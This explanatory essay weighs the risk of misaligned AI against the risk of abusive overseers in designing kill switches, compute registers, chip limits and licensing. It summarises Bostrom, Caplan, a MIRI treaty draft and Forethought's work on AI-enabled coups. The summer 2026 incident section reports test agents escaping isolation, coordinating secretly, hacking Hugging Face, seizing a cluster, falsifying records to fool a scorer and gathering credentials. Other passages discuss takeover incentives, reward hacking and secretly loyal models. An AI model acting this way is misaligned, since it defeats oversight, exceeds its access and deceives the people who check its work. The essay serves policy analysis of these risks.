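# Weighing the risk of misaligned AI against the risk of abusive overseers when designing AI control infrastructure

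## What are the two risks, and why does one oversight system affect both?

Control infrastructure for artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the legal and technical means by which people track, limit or stop AI systems and the computing they run on. Examples include government powers to order a shutdown, registers of large computing centres, limits built into chips, and licences that require inspections. Supporters want these measures mainly to protect against AI systems that act against human interests. Critics answer that the same measures give great power to whoever runs them, and that a government, a faction or a company could use that power against people. The dispute predates current AI, but it reached legislators in 2026. In November, Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, released an expert panel's recommendations that would let state officials order the immediate shutdown of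 an AI system they judge dangerous, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

### The terms

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Suppose a shop tells an AI assistant to reduce the number of open complaints, and the assistant closes them all without answering any, leaving the customers no better off. Failures with higher stakes have already happened. OpenAI reported that models it was putting through cybersecurity tests in July 2026 got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Gulf News notes in *AI's kill switch* that these were research models running with reduced safeguards, and that OpenAI reported no effect on customer data.

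An AI takeover would go much further, with AI systems gaining decisive power over humanity against its will. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes takeover from humans using AI to seize power. He also describes several things that people could lose in a takeover. Under domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation takes away people's ability to feed and house themselves or to build a worthwhile life. Under disenfranchisement, no human has any influence over the course of civilisation, either as a voter or as a dictator. A human tyrant can inflict the first two on nearly everyone, but at least one human is still making decisions.

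Control infrastructure is like the basement of a block of flats, where meters record how much current each tenant draws, fuses cap it and a main switch cuts it off. The overseer is the person or body that operates this infrastructure, like the caretaker who holds the basement key. Abuse-of-oversight risk is the risk that an overseer, or someone who captures its position, uses control infrastructure to gain or keep illegitimate power. For example, the caretaker might cut off tenants who are organising against the landlord, or someone might take his key to do the same.

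### The main kinds of control infrastructure

The idea of shutdown powers comes from industry. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes emergency shutdown systems as a way for an organisation to quickly halt whatever it believes is contributing to a harmful event, and points to the equipment that stops refineries and chemical plants when conditions turn hazardous. The California recommendations apply this idea to AI for cases where a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after determining that one of several listed kinds of incident had occurred, whether or not the company had refused to act. A crude method can work against a rogue system on known servers. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation,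 told Peter Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026) that a local cut-off is technically trivial because "you literally unplug a cable", but that doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible. Even after a successful shutdown, some of the system's actions may still take effect, such as a payment it had already instructed a bank to make. Whoever operates the shutdown also gains the power to take a service away from everyone who relies on it. This power can influence a company without being used, because a company that fears a shutdown order has a reason to please the person who can give one.

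Compute tracking follows the chips and processing capacity (the "compute") that people use to train and run AI. The most capable systems need large numbers of specialised chips, so an overseer who knows who owns and rents them has some chance of noticing an undeclared training run or a system running where it should not be. Vermeer points out that defenders can isolate a system only if they know where it is, so a shutdown power may be unusable without tracking. California's panel wants developers to disclose how much compute they devote to automating AI development. Tracking stops nothing on its own, but it gives the operator a map of other people's serious AI work, including that of commercial rivals and foreign states, who may never learn who has consulted it.

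With limits built into chips, a machine would need continuing permission to run. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, described one version to Hall in which every data-centre chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities each minute. This could stop a copy of a rogue system that nobody has located, provided the copy runs on chips with the mechanism. An order to a company works only if managers, engineers or police carry it out, and any of them may refuse. Whoever controls the keep-alive message could stop the chips without their help. A thief who stole the means of sending it could also act without them, at least to keep a forbidden system running.

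Licensing with monitoring acts earliest, because developers must meet conditions before they build or release a system, and inspectors check that they do. The Californian version would have independent auditors test models, and would require developers of large systems to show they can shut them down in an emergency. The state would also license the auditors, and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical skill. These measures help against a misaligned system only to the extent that the tests reveal the misalignment. If a government also licenses developers, it decides who may build advanced AI, and its inspectors see inside the firms that do.

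### Two errors

One risk is that a society lacks the means to stop a dangerous AI system when it needs to. The other is that it builds those means and an overseer uses them against opponents, rivals or the public. Britain accepted some of the first risk when it declined a kill-switch power that Lord Clement-Jones had proposed as an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* reports the government's reasoning that the country cannot simply turn AI off, and that blocking models at home would not stop people elsewhere from building or misusing them. This is a decent argument against relying on a national switch, but a weaker argument against having it, since some dangerous systems will be running on servers within reach.

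Avoiding one error does not require committing the other. A shutdown order is easy to enforce against a law-abiding company, which runs its models on known machines and obeys. It is hard or impossible to enforce against a system that has copied itself onto unidentified machines. An opposition party's campaign software is therefore easier to shut down than an escaped AI, and a badly designed shutdown power could fail to stop the escaped AI while still working well for an abusive overseer.

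Outsiders will also struggle to tell a prudent order from an abusive one. Nitzberg worries that people may have to pull the lever before they have all the information. If they pull it in time, there will be little evidence that a disaster was coming. Without that evidence, a dishonest overseer can claim to have saved the country, and an honest one can look like a tyrant. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that lawmakers want kill switches without making clear who would use them, on what, and when the use would be justified. Writing down clear answers beforehand would at least give courts and newspapers a standard for judging an order.

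### Three routes to abuse

Officials can abuse their power even when nobody disputes their right to hold office. For example, a minister facing an election could declare an opposing campaign's AI tools a safety hazard and have them suspended until after the vote. Ambition is one motive among several. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), quotes a warning from Julian Sanchez about surveillance systems in the hands of people who act from "panic, malice, or a misguided confidence" in their own judgement of the public good. Even a sincere official could act from panic or misguided confidence.

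A faction can also capture the office, in which case the character of the person appointed to it does not matter. Bostrom mentions that during the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in the Soviet Union, the plotters at one point held all three of the briefcases that controlled the country's nuclear weapons. The system's designers had presumably given much thought to foreign attack, but in this case authority over the equipment changed hands while the equipment stayed in place.

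A company can gain power without public office or a coup by shaping the rules for its own benefit. It might press for licence conditions so expensive that only the largest developers can meet them, or for a safety standard that matches its own product. Evidence from California suggests a milder form of such influence. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so they can keep working with them, Jefferson Public Radio reported. The panel suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them. This dependence can raise both risks, because an auditor worried about getting the next contract may be lenient about both a dangerous model and the firm's conduct.

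The routes need different defences. A right of appeal restrains an official who still obeys the courts. It does little once a faction controls the courts as well, and it may not restrain a company whose preferred rule became law in the normal way.

### Bostrom and Caplan on the trade-off

Bostrom wrote about technology in general, with AI as one example. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and none has been drawn so far. He asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb could have been made with only glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A ban on the materials would have been close to hopeless, and among millions of people somebody would have been willing to use such a bomb.

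Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably intercept every individual who prepares an atrocity, no institution reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause destruction even if it badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

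General protection would then require far stronger policing and global governance than exist now. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers look into anything suspicious. He calculates that watching the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

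He acknowledges that surveillance in such a system could help despots protect themselves from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. A world government captured by a harmful ideology or a special interest group might never permit the experiments that would show people a better way to live. Building "turnkey totalitarianism" creates a risk even if the system is left on standby and nobody intends to use it.

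Bostrom's case for perhaps building it anyway is largely that a monitoring system takes years to construct, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. A careful project begun in a calm period might even lower the risk of tyranny if it prevents a harsher one from being thrown together in a crisis. Designers could also require permission from several independent parties before the system operates. Bostrom doesn't judge the overall balance, but says the case for these capacities grows roughly in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

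The economist Bryan Caplan examined the risk of lasting totalitarian rule in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their systems were most secure when they were starving millions. The regimes softened because successors such as Khrushchev and Deng were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Caplan thinks a major reason for this was that the elite could see richer and freer countries next door. A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours, so he fears political unification more than surveillance. He expects surveillance would do little to make such regimes last longer, since the real threat to them comes from hidden sceptics inside the ruling party. If he is right, a single worldwide authority over compute should worry people much more than a national shutdown law.

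Caplan argues that the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement accepts that the world faces a grave danger which only great sacrifice can avert. He grants that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. But he thinks the historical case for moderation and inaction is stronger than frightened people suppose, and notes that countries which waged total war on poverty often starved. Bostrom suggested to him in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect against a totalitarian one better than the status quo does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger was what it might become with no free country left outside it. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last a thousand more,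 though in a post on Econlib (2008) he added that he had never lost sleep over the idea that campaigns against global warming or asteroids would end that way.

The problems Caplan cites as having turned out to be tolerable are necessarily ones that people survived, so they are a poor guide to the danger his opponents most need him to address, one that would leave no survivors. Bostrom's argument is also weak on evidence, because his black balls are hypothetical, whereas the tyrannies in Caplan's chapter existed.

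Each man accepts that the other's danger is real, so they disagree mainly about particular measures. A rule that a company must be able to switch off its own servers gives an overseer little power to misuse, but it does nothing about copies of an AI running elsewhere. If every advanced chip in the world needed a regular signal from one authority to keep running, that authority might be able to stop a system that no other measure could reach, but it would also have a veto over most of the world's advanced computing. Most real proposals fall between these two, and people who fear rogue AI and people who fear the overseer will keep judging them differently until they can say how much each proposal lowers one risk and raises the other.

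## Why do some people put misaligned AI first?

People who fear misaligned AI more than its overseers argue from four premises. Companies may soon build AI systems far more capable than people. Nobody can yet reliably set or check the aims of such systems. A system with the wrong aims may have reason to seek power. People could not undo a successful takeover.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, warn about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They expect it to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with methods remotely like today's. Four members of MIRI's governance team have since drafted a treaty to prevent that. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation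 of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), relies on a weaker claim than the book's: even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a worldwide halt.

### The four premises

Several AI companies say they want to build systems that surpass people at every cognitive task. Scher and colleagues think progress could speed up sharply once AI systems can do AI research, because each generation would then help to build the next. The independent forecasts they cite put the median date for that between 2028 and 2033. If superintelligence were a century away, the rest of the argument could still be sound, but there would be little reason to build intrusive controls now.

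The premise about aims comes from how developers make modern AI. They use an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more until the system performs well. Nobody can read a goal off those numbers or write one in, so developers can only test the system and guess how it will act elsewhere. Scher and colleagues point out that companies have not solved even much easier problems, such as "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to produce what its developer tried to prevent) and "reward hacking" (earning a high score by a route that the developer did not intend). Jailbreaks are weak evidence here, since they involve a person misusing a model and reveal little about what the model would pursue on its own. Reward hacking is more relevant because models do it without being asked.

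An AI with the wrong aim could have reason to seek power, because money, computing capacity and freedom from interference help with almost any long-term aim. Even a mundane aim could give it a reason to resist shutdown, since it cannot achieve anything once people have switched it off. Scher and colleagues describe two ways this could end in extinction. The AI might kill people deliberately, for example to stop them from building a rival AI, or people might die as a side effect of how it used the planet.

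The last premise distinguishes AI takeover from most industrial accidents. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find the fault and the manufacturer repairs the rest of the fleet. An AI system that had taken over could prevent people from repairing it. Scher and colleagues also expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so powerful that a failure could not be undone. If they are right, years of safe experience with weaker systems would falsely reassure people.

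### Control before the question of who controls

People who put misaligned AI first argue that nobody knows how to ensure that a superintelligence does what its owner wants. Many people fear that a few technologists will use superintelligence to rule the world, but in this camp's view, they could do so only if they could control it, so it hardly matters who owns the system if nobody can.

Suppose a billionaire builds a superintelligence and orders it to make Mars habitable. If it follows the order literally and cares about nothing else, it might strip the Earth for materials, killing him and everyone else. He needs it to follow his intentions, but he has no settled intentions about most of the choices it will face, such as whether to fell half of California's redwoods to finish a few months sooner. The AI could ask him, but the questions would be endless, and a superintelligence could steer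 his answers by how it phrased them. He may also give orders when drunk that he would regret the next day. To serve him well, the AI would have to care about what he would want after careful reflection, and avoid changing him to make him easier to please. A developer who could build that would have solved most of the problem of aligning an AI with humanity as a whole.

On this view, a dictatorship run through superintelligence is possible but hard to achieve, because most attempts would end with the would-be dictator dead or controlled by the AI. People who make this argument usually grant that the risk of dictatorship returns once somebody solves alignment, the task of giving an AI the aims its developers and users intend. Some people want terrible things, and a method that could make an AI serve everyone could probably make it serve one of them.

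The argument is persuasive about superintelligence but much less so about weaker systems. A dictator needs cameras that recognise dissidents and drones that fire on command, and AI well short of superintelligence could run both without understanding his deepest values. If these weaker systems arrive first, people will have to settle who controls AI long before anyone finds out whether superintelligence is controllable.

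### How easy would takeover be?

The premise about power-seeking contains several conditions. To attempt a takeover deliberately, an AI must be able to make long plans and carry them out, and takeover must be among the plans it considers. It must also care about what happens in the world over a period long enough for a takeover to serve its goals. An AI that cares only about delivering a coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a week. Developers want some of these traits, because an assistant that manages a year-long project has to plan and care how the project turns out, but they have no obvious reason to build one that cares about the next million years.

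Even an AI with all these traits needs an incentive. Its choice would depend on:

- how well it could do by its own standards without a takeover
- how much more it would get from a successful one
- how averse it is to the lying or violence required
- how likely it is to succeed
- how bad a failed attempt would be for it

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at S, a failed one at F and carrying on peacefully at B. If it maximises expected value, it should attempt a takeover only when its chance of success is greater than (B − F) / (S − F). With S at 100, F at 0 and B at 90, it needs a better than 90 per cent chance. If B falls to 50, it needs only a better than 50 per cent chance. An aversion to the lying and violence that a takeover requires would lower S. If S falls to 85, with B back at 90, no chance of success is high enough.

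The usual argument that AI would seize power assumes that it would be almost certain to succeed, by any of many routes. If so, even a slight preference for ruling would be reason enough to try, and an AI with a firm rule against one method could choose another that the rule does not cover. Without near-certain success, the conclusion depends much more on the details, and fairly crude training against deception might be enough to stop the AI from trying. Most people live among others whose values differ from theirs and never try to seize power, partly because they would probably fail.

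Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that AI systems will keep improving until they can take over easily. That may be true, but people would encounter weaker systems first. If those systems find rebellion too risky, they could do useful work, including improving computer security and researching how to align their successors. The disagreement is then about whether people can use that period well enough, rather than whether the first mistake kills everyone.

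### The incidents of summer 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence in this debate so far that didn't come from a designed demonstration. It was larger and began earlier than the first announcements suggested. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 12 May an agent (a running copy of a model that takes actions on a computer) in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. On 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know that the agents had an improvised message board. Their repairs happened to erase it, but agents set up another on 8 July.

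METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, sent three researchers to examine what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack, which reached Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Over the following week, agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion, OpenAI's security staff received the alert that led them to the problem.

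Some evidence supports the premise that developers cannot yet check what their systems are doing. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 per cent of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records they evaluated contained small falsifications. In the cases they saw, the agents meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. The agents did not seem interested in disguising their written reasoning, which often stated explicitly what they were trying to do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI still failed to act on several warning signs.

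The evidence about aims is more mixed. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test of 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the message board. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could pass without a genuine solution. OpenAI adds that the effort was pointless because the scorer did not make the check that the agents were trying to satisfy. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring what it could do, with some caution.

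All this looks like an extreme case of cheating on an exam. The agents could plan and cared about an outcome, but there is no sign of the long horizon that a takeover would require. Nobody has shown that they wanted anything that would outlast the test, and activity on the board fell sharply as their runs ended.

Two findings are harder to dismiss. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. The power-seeking premise predicts this sort of behaviour, though here it was on a small scale and for a petty goal. Wijk and colleagues also saw agents run experiments to get results that would help others, even though this would probably ruin their own chances of passing. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do that. Agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and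 wrong, but over 90 per cent of those active on the board at its height joined anyway. Wijk and colleagues record one that refused after judging another agent's conduct malicious.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand transcripts. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI also asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so they did not examine the earlier training or the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. One of them, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. METR wants future investigators to ask whether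 agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Until somebody answers those questions, the attack is better evidence that control over AI systems is weak than that the systems want to replace us.

### What if alignment is tractable?

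OpenAI's explanation of the attack also supports people who worry more about abusive overseers. Its staff found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. Engineers may be able to fix a fault when they know its cause. If they keep finding and fixing such faults as systems improve, alignment could turn out to be a difficult but ordinary engineering problem, and AI systems might do much of the research. The main danger would then be people giving harmful orders to obedient machines. A government that had built sweeping controls against rogue AI would have given an overseer more power to counter a threat that was already shrinking.

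Scher and colleagues think a plan to automate alignment research might work if companies were far more cautious than they are now, but they would not rely on it. Early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to use. To have good reason to trust the results, people would need the AIs doing the research to be aligned already, or a way to get honest work out of misaligned ones. They find both unlikely on their face. They add that a halt would still be useful even if alignment proved easy, because governments would need years to prepare for mass unemployment and extreme concentrations of power.

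That is a good reply to anyone who is sure that alignment will be easy, but it doesn't establish that alignment will fail, and Yudkowsky and Soares need something close to that. The 10 per cent argument is easier to defend, but the other side can use it too. If a 10 per cent chance of extinction is intolerable, someone who sees a similar chance of permanent dictatorship can ask why that should be tolerable, particularly if the measures proposed to prevent extinction raise it. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course carries more of both risks than a halt. A private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and if the result were aligned, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology ever made. A halt would prevent anyone from building it and so remove that route to tyranny as well. This is their best argument to people who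 fear overseers, though it compares a halt with an unregulated race and leaves out milder rules.

### The price of a halt

Under the MIRI draft, governments would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Several well-known models had already exceeded that limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and an international technical body would see the training code and data. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, but could not retrain them extensively. The halt might last for decades.

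To enforce this, governments would have to know where the chips are. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Each country would have 120 days to find and gather such clusters, and would then have to update its register at least every 90 days. The limit is 16 because, at realistic speeds, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so somebody with an undeclared cluster could not easily complete a forbidden run.

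Better algorithms would undermine that calculation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years it would have fallen by a factor of 27, and the two-year job would take about four weeks. They therefore want governments to restrict research as well, including work on more efficient training and better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues dislike this part of their plan, but they argue that if the research continued, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which they think would be wrong and might not work.

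Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions first and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on their AI facilities. The same would apply to countries that never signed. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

Scher and colleagues admit that no government is ready to agree to this. But some American politicians have moved in the same direction. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology, as Common Dreams reports. That agency would answer to one president, whereas the MIRI draft divides authority between two rival states.

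### Safeguards in the MIRI draft

That division is the draft's main protection against abuse. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could act only by unanimous agreement, and either member could veto a decision by the technical body. The head of that body would serve a four-year term, renewable once, and the council could dismiss them early. In an emergency, the head could immediately change the computing limits or the boundaries of forbidden research, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

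Other provisions limit what inspectors and enforcers could do. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of a training facility. No country would have to accept more than 20 surprise inspections a year unless the council changed the limit, and each country would have a say in who inspected it. Companies could still own their chips. Governments would have to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. A state that attacked an AI facility would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and could not use the attack to seize territory or change a regime. The council would review each attack afterwards.

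A veto that stops an overseer from abusing the system can also stop it from catching the violation that the treaty exists to prevent. A surprise inspection needs the council's unanimous approval, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own secret project. Each could still spy on the other, and the draft relies heavily on this spying. The review of attacks has the same problem, because a council member that had launched one would help decide whether it was justified.

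The larger gap is in protecting citizens from their own government, because these safeguards mostly protect governments from one another. Scher and colleagues suggest that narrow legal powers and transparency could protect citizens, but leave the details to national law. The whistleblower rules cover people who report breaches of the treaty or activities that risk human extinction. It is unclear whether they would cover an official who revealed that her government was using its register of AI researchers to watch its critics. The critics could not bring a complaint themselves, because only states can use the draft's procedure for settling disputes.

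## Why do others put captured or authoritarian overseers first?

Under the MIRI draft, citizens mostly rely on national law for protection from their own governments. People who fear overseers more than rogue AI doubt that this protection would survive advanced AI, because it has always depended on rulers needing people's cooperation. A ruler who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to hold the streets, officials to carry out his orders and workers to keep the power stations running. He fails if enough of them refuse, but their refusal would no longer stop him if AI could do their jobs.

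Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power in which AI does work that once needed many human supporters. The researchers think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of advanced AI projects. They also think a coup could happen even in an established democracy. Such a coup could also be a step towards human takeover, in which one person or a small group gains decisive power over humanity.

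They have in mind AI well beyond what existed when they wrote. It could outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and could control robots that replace soldiers. They calculate that if such AI needed no more computation than a human brain, one project could run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030. Each copy would work around the clock, about five times a human employee's hours, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The comparison with the brain is a large assumption. If AI needed a thousand times as much computation, the lower figure would fall to 5 million workers, still a very large staff for one person to command.

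### A workforce that cannot refuse

The simplest danger is an AI workforce that obeys only the head of an institution. Forethought's researchers don't expect this to happen by default, since armies and governments will face pressure to buy systems that follow the law. But leaders have ordinary reasons to prefer obedience. A company's managers might argue that ethical scruples make an AI engineer less productive, and train it to follow any legal instruction. It would then help with schemes that are wrong but not yet illegal.

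Even a well-meaning designer would struggle to write the right rule for whom military robots should obey. Suppose a president and a supreme court disagree about whether an election was valid, and each gives orders to the army's robots. A human officer might stall, call colleagues or resign. If the robots give priority to the commander-in-chief, the president wins. If they decide for themselves what the law requires, machines are settling a constitutional question, and the president could use another AI to write legal arguments that persuade them. In wartime, generals might deploy whatever robots were ready without addressing the problem.

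### Loyalties that inspectors miss

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. Such a system would work normally for an army or ministry until that person or group ordered it to act. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that conceal an aim until they can act on it. In 2025 Forethought's researchers judged this sort of deception basic and easy to discover, and thought that building it into a leading model took so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice.

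They expect both obstacles to shrink. More capable models could hide an aim better, and once AI does most AI research, a chief executive could have it insert the loyalty without telling any human. One order would be enough, because each generation of models could build the same loyalty into the next. Careful tests by the army might then come years too late, because the models that designed its weapons would already be compromised and could help the weapons pass.

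Detection methods will improve too, and nobody knows which side will gain more. The researchers' main worry is that outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are examining, and may not get to see its training data or its models' inner workings.

### Capabilities that only a few people can use

If everyone had equally powerful AI, people could use it to resist anyone trying to seize power. Forethought's researchers expect fewer projects to be able to compete, and fewer people inside each project to be able to use its best systems. They cite an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027. The first project to automate its own research could also pull far ahead, and a government might merge the leading projects to keep their work from terrorists and rival states.

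Restricting access within a project is often sensible, because a model that is very good at hacking shouldn't be available to everyone, but a chief executive or head of state may insist on an exemption for himself. Companies also already use models internally for months before releasing them. If AI research sped up until a year's progress took a month, a three-month delay would leave outsiders the equivalent of three years behind.

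These dangers strengthen one another. Someone with sole use of the best AI can give it secret loyalties that no outsider has the tools to find, and an AI with such loyalties can deliberately do poor work for everyone else.

### A president's path and a chief executive's path

In one scenario, a president faces a hostile foreign power and an election he expects to lose. His generals, afraid of falling behind, rush to buy robot units. He insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and the designers never settle what the robots should do if his orders break the law. After the vote, he declares the result fraudulent and sends the robots to the legislature and the television stations. He doesn't need the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Officials walk out in protest, but AI systems keep collecting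 taxes and running the police.

A chief executive starts with less authority and needs more deception. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer to him and has them make every later model secretly loyal to him. His company is so far ahead that the defence ministry has no comparable supplier, and only the company has the expertise to check the product. The ministry builds its models into drones, vehicles and communications, and he waits for a good moment to give the order. He could also use superior hacking tools to take over other companies' robots, or build weapons in a factory with no human workers to report him.

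Forethought's researchers also describe a slower route that needs no robots, in which a head of state removes checks on his power one at a time, using AI to watch opponents, censor critics, produce propaganda and find loopholes in the constitution. This is easier to believe than the robot coup because elected leaders have dismantled democracies this way without AI.

### What control infrastructure adds

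None of these plots requires control infrastructure, and the chief executive's would be easier if nobody inspected his company. Forethought's researchers themselves recommend more government oversight of leading AI projects, alongside safeguards inside them. But a plotter who controlled the infrastructure for stopping rogue AI could use it to get much of what he would otherwise lack.

He could use a register of compute to decide which of his competitors' buildings to seize or which of their networks to attack.

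An overseer with the power to shut down AI systems could gain exclusive access to advanced AI without building anything better. Suppose a government project has a fifth of a country's advanced compute and four companies share the rest. If the government orders the companies to halt, its share of the compute still running rises from 20 per cent to 100 per cent as soon as they obey. The government might justify the order by citing a real incident at one company and describing the halt at the other three as a precaution.

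The overseer could also plausibly argue for exempting itself, on the grounds that it needs powerful AI to examine other people's systems or that outside inspectors would endanger military secrets. The most capable system in the country might then be the only one without an independent check. The same researchers advise governments not to centralise AI development unless they must do so to reduce other risks. That condition doesn't settle the main dispute, because people who fear misaligned AI most will often think a government has met it.

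Fear of a coup could lead to capture. A president who believes that the head of an AI company might seize power could install political allies to supervise or run the laboratories, so that whoever gained such power would at least be on his side. He could sincerely describe this as preventing a coup, but his opponents would think he was preparing one and want their own people in the same jobs. Leaders have taken similar risks before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union supported foreign dictators of doubtful loyalty during the Cold War.

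Forethought's researchers reply that even very powerful leaders have good reason to want strong protections for everyone if they imagine not knowing who will end up in control. Allies can also turn on the person who appointed them. These arguments should persuade most politicians and executives, since only one faction can win a contest for control, but they are less likely to persuade someone who thinks he is already winning.

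### Why the new regime might last

Caplan thought that totalitarian regimes soften when successors lack the founder's zeal, and that hidden sceptics inside the ruling party threaten them most. AI could weaken both limits. A ruler who no longer needs a party could replace even his closest allies with AI systems, leaving no colleague to plot against him or inherit his office. Strikes would put little pressure on him because he would not need workers' labour. He could also instruct AI systems to pursue his aims after his death, perhaps indefinitely.

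Caplan's other hope was that people could see freer countries abroad. Forethought's researchers fear that very rapid progress could give one country extreme dominance. Whoever seized that country might then control the world, and no freer country would remain for people to see. The result could be lock-in, a state of affairs that later generations cannot reverse.

All this requires much more of AI than the coup does. The systems would have to preserve the ruler's aims through decades of repairs and upgrades, and apply them to events he never imagined, without anyone else gaining control of them. He might also change his mind, as Khrushchev's generation did about terror. Durability is therefore the most speculative part of the argument, and Caplan had no permanent totalitarian regime to study. But the possibility of permanence explains why people who accept even a small chance of such a regime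 worry so much about it.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Defense Department tested how far a supplier can limit a government's use of AI. Much of the evidence is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for the department's work had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

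Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In a January 2026 essay, he called for firm limits on the abuse of AI by democratic governments. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

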